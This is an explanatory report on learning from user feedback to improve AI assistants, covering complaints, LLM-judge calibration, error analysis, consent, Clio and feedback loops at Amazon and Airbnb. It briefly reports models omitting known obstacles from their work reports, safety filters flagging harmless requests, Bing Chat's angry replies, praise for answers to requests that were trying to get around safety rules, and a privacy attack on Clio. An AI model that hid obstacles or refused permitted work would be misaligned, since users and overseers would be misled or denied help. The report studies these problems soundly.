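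Users complain more than they praise, partly because an unhappy user has to write again to get a better answer, while a happy one gains nothing by it. Nam and colleagues found negative wording in about 7% of the messages to Google's coding assistant and positive wording in about 1%. Conversations with negative wording averaged about ten messages, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones.

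Nobody can read all these messages, so developers use models to find the feedback. When Liu and colleagues tried this in 2025 with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, it found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. A model did better on Google's simpler task of classifying the tone, agreeing with people on 75% of a test sample. Google's researchers first had to separate developers' own words from the error messages they had pasted in, because the model tended to classify these as negative.

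Developers who wrote more negatively in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (correlation 0.15). Nam and colleagues acknowledge that tone is also a poor guide to correctness, because users can be annoyed by a right answer that they don't understand.

### Learning from complaints

A training loop has to turn complaints into better replies automatically, and researchers disagree about how well this works.

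Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praise a model for answering inappropriate requests. They measured the toxicity of 1,000 messages in each of several groups, and the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than messages chosen at random. In LMSYS, many of the users who praised such answers were trying to get around the model's safety rules. Simply rewarding replies that users praised and penalising those they criticised would therefore teach a model to comply with inappropriate requests.

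Liu and colleagues focused on complaints instead. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn a complaint. In one condition it saw only the request, and in the other it also saw the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models on 20,000 conversations from each condition and tested them on two sets of questions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Training on WildChat answers informed by complaints raised the score of one of these models, Vicuna-7B, on one test but lowered it on another. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short, two-part questions, its score rose from 6.09 to 6.38 after training on answers written from scratch and to 6.86 after training on those informed by complaints. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, its score rose from 26.0 to 28.0 with the answers written from scratch but fell to 23.4 with those informed by complaints.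 The other model, Mistral-7B, improved on both tests with either kind of answer, but on WildBench the answers informed by complaints helped it much less than those written from scratch. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that complaints are more useful than such results suggest. They took 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations and had two models revise the replies, once with the user's comment and once without it. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. The larger revising model succeeded in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. The smaller one succeeded in 53% with it and 26% without.

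They then looked at the cases where only the revision made with the comment had solved the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as an LLM judge (a model instructed to pick the better reply) and compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. It picked the successful revision in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. If LLM judges miss such improvements, a developer who relies on one may discard useful feedback.

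These figures from real conversations are uncertain. The automatic check tested whether a revision had dealt with the comment, but only one of the two revisions came from a model that was given the comment, so that revision had a built-in advantage. People also labelled 63 of the real cases, and their labels agreed only weakly with the automatic check (kappa of 0.24). The true success rates could therefore be quite different.

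The artificial cases are stronger evidence. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took good replies to difficult questions and had a model insert one error into each. For example, a database command that should have deleted only inactive users deleted all of them. Because the researchers knew the error, they could check the repair more reliably (kappa was 0.81). When simulated feedback gave the remedy, the larger model's success rate rose from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 49% to 81%. Telling the models only that something was wrong still raised their success rates by about 3 and 10 percentage points, respectively, which suggests that a thumbs-down without explanation has some value.

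The judge made mistakes here too. When only the revision made with feedback had removed the error, the judge preferred that revision in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. Yet when it compared the original replies with the damaged ones, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It could evidently detect an error when the replies were otherwise almost identical, but often missed it when they also differed in style.

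Hong and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked 26 models to predict whether users had liked or disliked a reply. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the liked replies but only 62% of the disliked ones. A model they trained on about 17,000 real ratings recognised 82% of the liked replies and 72% of the disliked ones.

A judge's lack of context does not fully explain the earlier results, however. Liu and colleagues also compared their two kinds of answers directly, using a reward model. The model scored the answer informed by the complaint higher in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases when given only the request, and in 48% and 44% when also given the complaint. Withholding the complaint had accounted for most of the deficit, but the informed answers still had no advantage when it was included.

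The difference may arise because the model given the complaint in Liu and colleagues' experiment was also given the old, flawed answer, which may have hurt its performance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues included the old answer in both conditions, so their experiment better isolates the complaint's effect. Their work supports using a complaint to repair the reply that caused it. But they did not train a model on the revisions, so it remains unclear whether doing so would improve answers to other people's requests.

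A more direct method is to train on users' follow-up messages. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports that a follow-up has almost no effect on training if it is unrelated to the reply, as when a user requests an email and then asks for 27 × 4. This removes one source of noise, but praise for a harmful answer could still affect the model because it is related to the reply.

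### Permission to use conversations

Developers need permission to store conversations and train on them, and the default setting influences whose conversations they get. Before Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company trained on conversations from Free, Pro and Max accounts only if users had opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) explains that under the new terms Anthropic may use these conversations unless users opt out.

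When they sign up for Claude, new users choose whether to allow training on their conversations. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Users can change their choice at any time in their privacy settings. The new terms cover only new or resumed conversations, and Anthropic does not use deleted conversations in future training. It keeps data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if the user refuses. It also keeps feedback on replies for five years, so pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button affects the user's privacy. Wheeler notes that Anthropic may still process some content from people who have opted out.

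The change does not apply to commercial services, such as Claude for Work and the API. Consumer conversations may therefore reveal little about how companies use the same models.

The conversations in *UXBench*, from early 2026, came from users of the Chinese assistant who opted in to sharing their logs for research and improvement of the service. The researchers removed identifying details. Opting in gives clearer consent, but volunteers may be unusually enthusiastic or unusually relaxed about privacy. An opt-out system reaches more people, including some who never thought about the setting, but it still misses those who object.

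The travel team would face the same problem if it trained only on conversations that travellers agreed to share. If its terms allow, it can compare the cancellation rates of travellers who share their conversations and those who don't. A large difference would mean that the shared conversations don't represent the rest well.

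## Finding and counting failures in conversations

The travel team knows from ratings, complaints and cancellations that some conversations go badly, but not what goes wrong or how often. To find out, it can use error analysis, in which people read conversations, note what went wrong, sort the notes into categories and count the notes in each. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, describe a version they teach to engineers. They base their advice on experience with real projects, not on experiments.

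### Reading and sorting

The team starts with a random sample of all conversations, to estimate how common each failure is, and a sample of complaints, to find rarer failures that the random sample may miss. In 100 random conversations, a failure that affects 3% of all conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but one that affects 0.5% has only a 39% chance.

A reader goes through each conversation and notes, in ordinary words, the first thing that went wrong. Later mistakes often follow from the first, so counting them all would exaggerate the problem. For example, if the assistant misreads a date, it will also quote the wrong fare and suggest a hotel for the wrong night. However, this method undercounts failures that tend to come late in a conversation, and some of them will seem to appear only after the team has fixed the earlier ones.

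In their longer guide, *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar advise readers to record anything that makes the product less useful, even if the model isn't at fault, and to look for the causes later. Their example is a support assistant that tells a customer an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, perhaps because it has no way to fetch one.

The team then groups the notes into categories. "Took 5/6 as 6 May" and "thought 'next Friday' meant this Friday" both go under "wrong date". Husain and Shankar suggest reading about 100 varied conversations, and more if new ones still add or change categories. They want a person to read at least the first 30 without a model's suggestions, which could bias what the reader notices. Software can help after that. The tool in Husain's *Automating Error Analysis* (2026) updates the categories as a person writes notes, checks earlier conversations for each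 new pattern and picks the next ones to read.

Leaving the whole job to a model is riskier. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested whether models could classify the errors in debates between AI agents. The models sometimes recognised broad categories of error but were unreliable on specific ones, such as those that depend on whether a later reply repaired an earlier mistake.

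### Counting and ranking

Suppose the travel team reads 100 random conversations and 50 complaints:

| First thing that went wrong | Random conversations | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a stated wish, such as "no overnight stops" | 9 | 12 |
| Asked for an unnecessary confirmation | 5 | 3 |
| Booked the wrong date | 3 | 4 |
| Gave a rambling reply | 2 | 24 |
| Other | 1 | 5 |
| Nothing | 80 | 2 |

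Rambling replies account for almost half the complaints but only 2% of the randomly sampled conversations. As with ratings, the team can't calculate a failure rate from complaints because it doesn't know how many people stayed silent. It also can't tell from complaints which failure is most common, since travellers notice a rambling reply at once but can easily miss a wrong date.

The random sample does give rates, though rough ones. With 3 wrong dates in 100 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8.5%.

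Wrong dates rank third by frequency but first by severity. Multiplying frequency by a severity score would give a single ranking, but someone would have to invent the scores. Husain and Shankar discourage elaborate weighted totals because a rise from 3.2 to 3.7 doesn't show what improved for users. They suggest reporting failures that should block a release separately from those the team can tolerate. The team also keeps the failed conversations to replay on later versions.

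Some failures don't show in the transcript. *MonitrLLM* (2026) examined 194 conversations together with users' ratings and their notes on how things turned out, and found failures in 45. Most were recognisable only with the user's note, since a reply could look plausible and still miss what the person was trying to do. The most common failure was misinterpreting the request, with 15 cases and an average rating of 2.80. Seven conversations had factual errors, with an average rating of 3.57, but the true number was probably higher because users did not always fully detect such errors. Before anyone reads a transcript, the travel team can attach any cancellations and later calls to staff, which would provide some of the same information.

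### Criteria that change during reading

People also change their minds about what counts as a failure. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues saw this when they tested EvalGen, a program that helps developers build automatic checks (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). They gave nine practitioners a task in which a model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, the participants edited them and graded some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen then chose the checks that best matched their grades.

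Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. Another participant could not decide how to treat hashtags: "I think it's hard to know until you see it." People need criteria to grade outputs but work them out by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

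The study was small, and each session lasted about an hour. The researchers supplied the task, and people might have firmer criteria for their own products. It is also hard to tell whether participants who relaxed a criterion had understood the task better or had just got used to the model's mistakes. Refusing to change criteria can also be a problem, as one participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades.

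Husain and Shankar recommend reading some conversations before writing detailed criteria, and giving one expert who knows the users the final say. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that also builds scoring rules from examples. It looks for features that are common to outputs with the same score and features that distinguish them from outputs with other scores.

When a team changes its definition of a failure, it has to regrade earlier conversations so that counts from before and after the change are comparable. Suppose it decides in April to stop counting requests for confirmation as failures on trips over £500. The failure count will fall even if the assistant hasn't changed. Regrading a sample of March conversations under the April definition lets the team separate the effect of the new definition from any real improvement.

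### Using a model to count

A team can read a few hundred conversations, but an assistant may have millions. An LLM judge can extend the count to all of them. The travel team gives the judge one yes-or-no question for each type of failure, such as "Did the assistant ignore a wish the traveller had stated?" The team doesn't need a judge for failures that ordinary code can detect, for instance by comparing the date in the confirmation with the date in the booking record.

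Judges make mistakes, such as overlooking genuine corrections, so the team measures its judge against conversations that people have labelled. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of sound conversations that it leaves unflagged. The flagged share of all traffic mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

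Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 12% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimate is

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3%

In 10,000 conversations, about 933 would be real failures, and the judge would flag 747 of them. It would also flag 453 of the other 9,067 conversations, so 38% of its flags would be false alarms. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

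Without the correction, the team would underestimate its progress, because the judge would flag 5% of conversations even if the assistant never failed. If a repair halved the true failure rate to 4.7%, the flagged share would fall only from 12% to 8.5%.

The labelled conversations need to include some that the judge didn't flag, because checking only flagged ones can't reveal the failures it missed. Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure. The team puts a few in the judge's instructions and divides the rest between improving those instructions and a final test. The test needs its own examples because those used to tune the instructions would overstate the judge's accuracy.

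Labels are also the main source of uncertainty. If the sensitivity and specificity above came from 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled sound conversations, the margin of error around 9.3% would be about 5 percentage points, by the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use. Most of that margin comes from the specificity, because most conversations are sound and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot set first, to find out whether the team needs more examples of failures or of sound conversations.

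For a single overall rate, the judge may not be worth the trouble. If people simply labelled 200 random conversations and the team ignored the judge, the margin would be about 4 points. A method called prediction-powered inference combines the two:

true rate ≈ human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in all traffic − judge's rate in sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge agrees with people. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, leaving only the human estimate. In this example λ would be about 0.6, and the margin would shrink to about 3 points. A judge is more valuable for finding failed conversations to read, or for comparing many languages or weeks.

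### When the judge's errors change

Comparisons between versions are less reliable, because a judge can make different mistakes on different models' replies. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one model graded two smaller models' answers to biology questions. The correction formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. This figure is 0 for a judge that guesses at random, and dividing by a number as low as 0.09 greatly magnifies small errors. In one biology comparison, using the same calibration for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

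The same thing could happen to the travel team. Suppose a new version often writes "I've matched all your preferences", and this claim causes the judge to miss more failures, lowering its sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60. The true failure rate is still 9.3%, but the judge now flags 10.1% of conversations. With the old calibration, the formula gives 6.8%, so the assistant appears to have improved when it hasn't. To avoid this, the team needs to label some of the new version's conversations too.

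Developers should also recheck the judge when they change its criteria, because it may not apply the new ones. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations about health and had a model reverse the criterion for each one, leaving the reply unchanged. A judge that follows its criterion should reverse its verdict every time, but the judge did so for only 16.8% of replies from one model and 32.2% of those from another. Some of the rewritten criteria may not have been exact opposites, but that is unlikely to explain such low figures.

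### What NVIDIA found and changed

*Adaptive Data Flywheel*, for example, reports that the team behind NVInfo, NVIDIA's employee assistant, collected 495 thumbs-down ratings in the first three months after release. For each reply, the system also recorded which specialist component handled the question, how the software rewrote it and what the search returned, so the team could trace a bad answer to the step that caused it.

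The team used an LLM judge to find questions sent to the wrong component. It flagged 140 cases, but only 32 were real errors, so 77% of the flags were false alarms. The paper nevertheless reports that the judge detected routing errors "at a rate of 77%". To find rewriting errors, people read 250 of the 495 negative cases and found ten. The paper estimates about 16 in all 495, although the rate in the sample would give about 20.

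The team replaced the large model behind each step with one about a tenth the size. For routing, it retrained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to replace one with 70 billion. For rewriting, it had another model generate about 5,000 training examples from four real mistakes.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 96% | 96% | 0.26 s | 0.08 s |
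| Rewriting | 73.8% | 77.5% | 1.9 s | 1.1 s |

Retraining was essential for the small routing model, which scored only 14% without it. But routing was no more accurate than before, so the main gains were in size and speed. The speed gain is modest for the user, who waits about one second less for an answer that took around twelve. The improvement in rewriting was measured on about 500 artificial test questions, and a difference of that size could be due to chance. The question about vacation days in Canada reached the right component afterwards, but the paper doesn't report whether the share of negative ratings fell.

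The two faults had caused less than a tenth of the negative ratings. A random sample of conversations would have shown how much the faults mattered to employees who never left a negative rating.

### Conversations that nobody may read

Error analysis depends on reading conversations, which often contain private information. NVIDIA's policies, for example, restricted the storage of complete questions and answers. Husain and Shankar advise teams with such restrictions to look first for users who agree to share their conversations, then for experts who already have permission to see them. They suggest removing identifying details next, and using invented conversations only as a last resort.

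Another approach is to have models read the conversations and show people only summaries. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for this. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another check removes any that still contain private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

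Analysts can use Clio to find failures by comparing two measurements across its groups of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety filters flagged the conversations in each group with how worrying Claude judged them to be. They found that the filters flagged many harmless requests for help with CVs, as well as combat statistics for characters in the game Dungeons & Dragons. For safety work like this, Anthropic relaxes some of Clio's privacy protections, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The travel team could similarly compare cancellation rates across groups to see which kinds of request go wrong most often.

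Clio's privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that an attack on a local copy of the system could leak private details from artificial medical chats into the summaries. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against its real service, and outside auditors could not identify any users in summaries it released in 2026.

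Google has developed systems with formal privacy guarantees. *Urania* (2025) uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. The system groups conversations and extracts keywords under this limit, and a model then writes the summaries (Knop and Liu, *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, 2025). These summaries are less useful than those made without the guarantee. The guarantee also protects each conversation separately, not everything one person has written. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that runs a model inside secure hardware to answer preset questions, such as whether the user is frustrated. Developers see only anonymous totals.

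### What clustering misses

In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns them not to treat the size of a group of conversations as a failure rate. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and each conversation goes into only one group, although about 10% cover several topics. If a traveller books a flight and then argues about a refund, the results may leave out one of the two topics.

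If analysts ask the model what the assistant did wrong in each conversation, it will report something, however trivial, and the results will overstate the problem. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Even then, the model can exaggerate faults, for instance by labelling a correct answer "overconfidence" because it contained no caveats. The 94% accuracy figure applies only to topics, so it doesn't show that the model judges the assistant's behaviour accurately.

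Rare failures, even serious ones, are easy to miss because the system discards small groups. A single booking that strands a family abroad would not appear in its results. A complaint or staff report is more likely to reveal it.

Anthropic recommends measuring how common a failure is by sorting conversations into fixed categories, and using the open-ended groups to understand what each category contains. But an LLM judge does the sorting, and calibrating it requires conversations that people can read. The outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat's public conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. A team that can't read its users' conversations therefore needs at least a small sample from users who have agreed to share them, despite the bias this introduces.

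## Turning what was found into a change

The travel team now has a list of failures and a rough rate for each, and most of the failures have more than one possible remedy. To stop the assistant ignoring wishes such as "no overnight stops", for example, the team could add a sentence to the system prompt, put a tick box in the interface or retrain the model. These remedies need different evidence and take different amounts of time. They also differ in how easy they are to undo, which matters because the diagnosis may be wrong. The table starts with the easiest:

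| Change | Evidence it needs | Typical speed | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface or instructions | A recurring failure in the transcripts | Minutes to days | Conversations that were going well under the old rule |
| Retrieval content | The document that was missing or wrong | Minutes to days | Answers that relied on the old documents |
| Routing | Questions labelled with the right component | Days to weeks | Questions that used to reach the right component |
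| Automatic query rewriting | Many failed requests, with what users tried next | A day, once the system exists | Requests that were right as they stood |
| Fine-tuning on corrected replies | Thousands of corrected or compared replies | Weeks | Skills that the examples don't cover |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward for every reply | Hours to months | Anything the reward doesn't measure |

A team that has kept the old weights can undo retraining within minutes by switching back to them, but this discards everything the model has learned since, including the improvements. The team can delete one instruction from a prompt and keep the rest, but to remove one habit from the weights it has to train again without the examples that taught it, or train the model out of it. It therefore makes sense to try the changes in the upper rows first. They still need testing, because even a short-lived change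 can do harm, as Anthropic's instruction to make its coding assistant less wordy did for four days.

### Limits and instructions

In February 2023, little more than a week after launching its search chatbot, Bing Chat, Microsoft drastically restricted the interface. Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune that the chatbot had been producing replies full of anger, fear and confusion. In one, it claimed to feel "betrayed and angry" after a user turned out to be a journalist. The strange replies tended to come late in long conversations, so Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 turns a day. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier messages from the model's input.

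Microsoft could impose the cap without retraining the model or knowing exactly why long conversations went wrong, but it needed some idea of who would lose out. In a statement quoted by Search Engine Land, the company said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure understates the cap's effect, because the cap also cut off every conversation between those two lengths.

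Microsoft then loosened the limits in steps. Within days it allowed 6 turns per conversation and 60 a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports a later increase from 10 and 120 to 15 and 150. By the end of March the limits were 20 and 200, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023). Small steps suit this kind of change because a five-turn cap, for example, prevents anyone from seeing how a sixth turn would go, which is evidence they need to judge whether the cap is still necessary.

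OpenAI used extra instructions to reduce a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, two models it released in November 2026. Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's safety documentation, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), notes that these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. If a model doesn't mention that a file was missing, the user may think the job is complete. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that adding the instructions to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduces these omissions.

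OpenAI had also used an instruction to curb its models' habit of mentioning goblins. An instruction is a quick remedy for a habit that came from training, but it leaves the habit in the weights. It also works only where somebody has added it. A business building its own product on GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't get the Codex instructions and may have to write its own.

### Documents and routing

If the travel assistant quotes last year's baggage allowance, the team should check the record of which documents the search returned before blaming the model. If the search returned an outdated page, correcting that page corrects every answer that depends on it, and the team can restore the old text just as quickly. If the right page exists but the search didn't return it, the fault is in the search, and adding another page about baggage may not help.

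Adding documents can also make answers worse. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that searches about 10,000 documents to suggest replies to customers. The engineers give the model only the eight best passages, because replies became less helpful when they gave it more. Under that limit, a page added to answer one question can push out a page needed to answer another.

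Routing involves a similar trade-off. Suppose the travel assistant has one component for refunds and another for changes to bookings, and too many refund requests go to the second. If the team adjusts the router to send more questions to the refund component, that component will receive more of the refund requests, but also some from people who only want a later flight. To measure both effects, the team needs labelled examples of questions the old router handled correctly and of questions it got wrong. NVIDIA's router was a separate small model, which makes a bad update easier to reverse because the main model stays the same.

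### Rewriting requests that usually fail

An assistant can also change the user's request before acting on it. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Amazon built to do this for its voice assistant Alexa. The system relies on people who rephrase a request after it fails. For example, Alexa's speech recogniser sometimes turned "play imagine dragons" into "play maj and dragons", and Alexa could not find the artist. Some customers gave up, but others repeated the request more clearly. The system can use these second attempts to rewrite later requests that would otherwise fail.

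The method has five steps:

1. Software divides three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers into sessions, in which no more than 45 seconds pass between one request and the next.
2. It replaces each request with Alexa's interpretation of it, such as "play music, album: Despicable Me". Different wordings with the same meaning then count together.
3. It gives each session an ending. The session failed if the user cut Alexa off with a word like "stop", or left after Alexa could not carry out the request. Otherwise it succeeded.
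4. It counts how often each interpretation leads to each other interpretation or ending, and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the present one.
5. For each starting request *s*, it scores every request *t* that people go on to make:

Score(*t*) = P(success | *t*) × Σ Pₙ(*t* | *s*)

Pₙ(*t* | *s*) is the probability that somebody who starts with request *s* makes request *t* exactly *n* steps later. Adding these probabilities up for every *n* from 0 gives the average number of times the person makes request *t*. Multiplying this average by the probability that *t* succeeds gives the share of sessions starting with *s* that end successfully with *t*.

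Suppose that after "play maj and dragons", 40% of people next say "play imagine dragons", 10% ask for pop music, 20% repeat themselves with the same result, and 30% give up. Those who repeat themselves face the same choices again, so the failed request occurs 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25 times per session on average. "Play imagine dragons" then occurs 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 times. If it succeeds 90% of the time and pop music succeeds 80% of the time, the scores are

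- imagine dragons: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- pop music: 1.25 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.10
- maj and dragons: 1.25 × 0 = 0

The system therefore rewrites "maj and dragons" as "imagine dragons". When the original request has the highest score, the system leaves it alone.

The real chain had about a million interpretations, too many to solve at once, so the engineers followed each path for at most five steps. Most users had succeeded or given up by then. The results went into a table of original requests and their replacements, which the software rebuilt every day. An automatic check kept out any rewrite that did significantly worse than the original wording.

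Annotators examined 5,679 of the rewrites and judged 93.4% of them accurate. A neural network that Ponnusamy and colleagues trained on pairs of failed and successful requests was right for only 55.2% of the same requests. One of its weaknesses was that it could not mark a request as good enough to leave alone. In an A/B test lasting more than two weeks, rewriting cut the rate of failed requests by over 30%. Three months after release, 11.8 rewrites were significantly better than the original for every one that was significantly worse. That ratio counts each rewrite once, however many people it affects, and a model classified which exchanges had gone badly.

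Because the method counts a session as successful whenever nobody objects, it can't distinguish people who got what they wanted from people who settled for something else. One bad rewrite changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne", which is a different album. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that errors of this kind arise when a request fails for a while and people ask for something similar instead. Other bad rewrites made requests vague. "Play swaggy playlist" became "shuffle my songs", probably because people had tried many different things after the original failed.

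Alexa makes these rewrites without asking, because asking every time would itself annoy users. That is reasonable for a song, which the listener can stop after a few seconds, but it would be reckless when booking a flight. The table also applies to every user. If most of the travel assistant's users lived in Britain, it might learn to rewrite "5/6" as "5 June" and then book the wrong date for Americans.

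Deleting a bad rewrite is quick, but by then it has already affected the logs. Once the system changes a request, users react to the rewrite, and the next day's table depends on those reactions. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), also from Amazon, examines this problem. A system that ignores its own influence increasingly makes rewrites it shouldn't and misses ones it should make. A version that accounted for how each of its rewrites had performed reduced failures by up to 31% and adapted faster when customers' preferences changed.

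### Corrections from customer-service staff

Alexa's users corrected the system by accident, while trying to get their music. At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues asked customer-service staff for corrections while they worked. The staff member sees two suggested replies to a customer's message and gives four kinds of feedback:

- **Preference:** which suggestion is better, and by how much.
- **Adoption:** whether the staff member used it, and why or why not.
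- **Relevance:** whether the documents behind the suggestion had anything to do with the customer's problem.
- **Missing knowledge:** which policy or other information the system should have found.

The first two kinds of feedback help to train the model that writes the replies, and the other two help to train the search.

Forty customer service workers in the United States tried this on more than 5,000 cases. Previously, annotators had worked through stored conversations in spreadsheets and a separate labelling program, and updating the models took three months. When the workers gave feedback during their normal work and it went into an automated training process, updates took weeks.

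Zhao and colleagues compared the original models with models retrained on the older offline annotations and on the new live ones:

| | Original | Offline annotations | Live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents that reached the top 75 results | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Top 8 results that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
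| Correctness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Agreement with people on which documents to cite (0 to 1) | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the retrained model's reply in 60% of cases and the original's in 33%. The rate at which staff used the suggestions rose by 4.5%.

In most rows, retraining on the offline annotations produced about half or more of the improvement, so much of the benefit came simply from retraining. The live annotations may also have had an advantage, because the test cases came from the same live system. The score in the bottom row is still poor after retraining. It is the number of documents cited by both the model and a person, divided by the number cited by either, so 0.134 means that they mostly cited different documents.

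Reviewers checked the feedback against what staff had sent and found some inconsistencies. For instance, some people rejected a suggestion for its formatting and then used the same formatting. In the pilot, 83% of the preferences stated live passed this check, compared with 64% of those collected offline. But only about 67% passed in a separate test on about 2,000 cases, so the live method's advantage may be smaller than the pilot suggests. The team used a language model to screen out unreliable examples before training, and it discarded 34.5% of those meant for the reply model. Screening improved the search and the citations but made no clear difference to helpfulness.

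That separate test also compared feedback given while a case was open with feedback given afterwards. Timing made a clear difference only for missing knowledge, where 76.5% of the immediate notes passed, compared with 63.9% of the later ones. People could still say afterwards which reply they preferred, but they were more likely to leave out information they had needed. A company that requires fast replies could therefore postpone the other three questions.

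How much staff time feedback takes is uncertain. Each of the four kinds took a median of one to two minutes, or roughly an hour a day in total for someone who annotated 11 cases. The means were much higher, at about 16 minutes per case for all four, or nearly three hours a day. Some of the long times may come from forms that people left open, since the 40 participants handled about as much work as colleagues who gave no feedback. The pilot was too short to show whether they would have kept giving feedback for a year.

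The choice of examples also affected what the model learned. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on pairs in which staff had called one reply better or much better, the helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only pairs in which the staff member had also used the preferred reply, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but the citation score rose to 0.137. A team that looked only at helpfulness would have chosen the first version, even though it lowered the citation score.

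Training on new examples alone can make a model worse at what it already does well. Airbnb's search ranked documents better when the engineers mixed recent annotations with older ones. Compared with using recent data alone, the precision of its top eight results was 8% higher on old cases and 4% higher on recent ones. When the travel team retrains a model to follow a "no overnight stops" request, the training data should therefore also contain ordinary bookings, including some with overnight stops that the traveller wanted.

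### Training on ordinary conversations

Most developers of assistants have no trained staff to annotate replies, but they can use complaints from users. In August 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to adults in the United States, partly to find out whether a chatbot could improve from public use. People could mark a reply with a thumbs-down and say what was wrong with it. Meta's researchers also worked on ways to recognise users who were trying to teach the chatbot bad behaviour, a problem Airbnb did not have with its own staff.

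*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes training models on users' written reactions and conversation histories. The history can reveal preferences that a user doesn't repeat every time, such as a vegan diet. Models trained this way did better than strong alternatives when results were measured for individual users, and written reactions also helped with reasoning tasks. The experiments used a fixed set of conversations. The researchers expect much larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations, but that remains to be tested.

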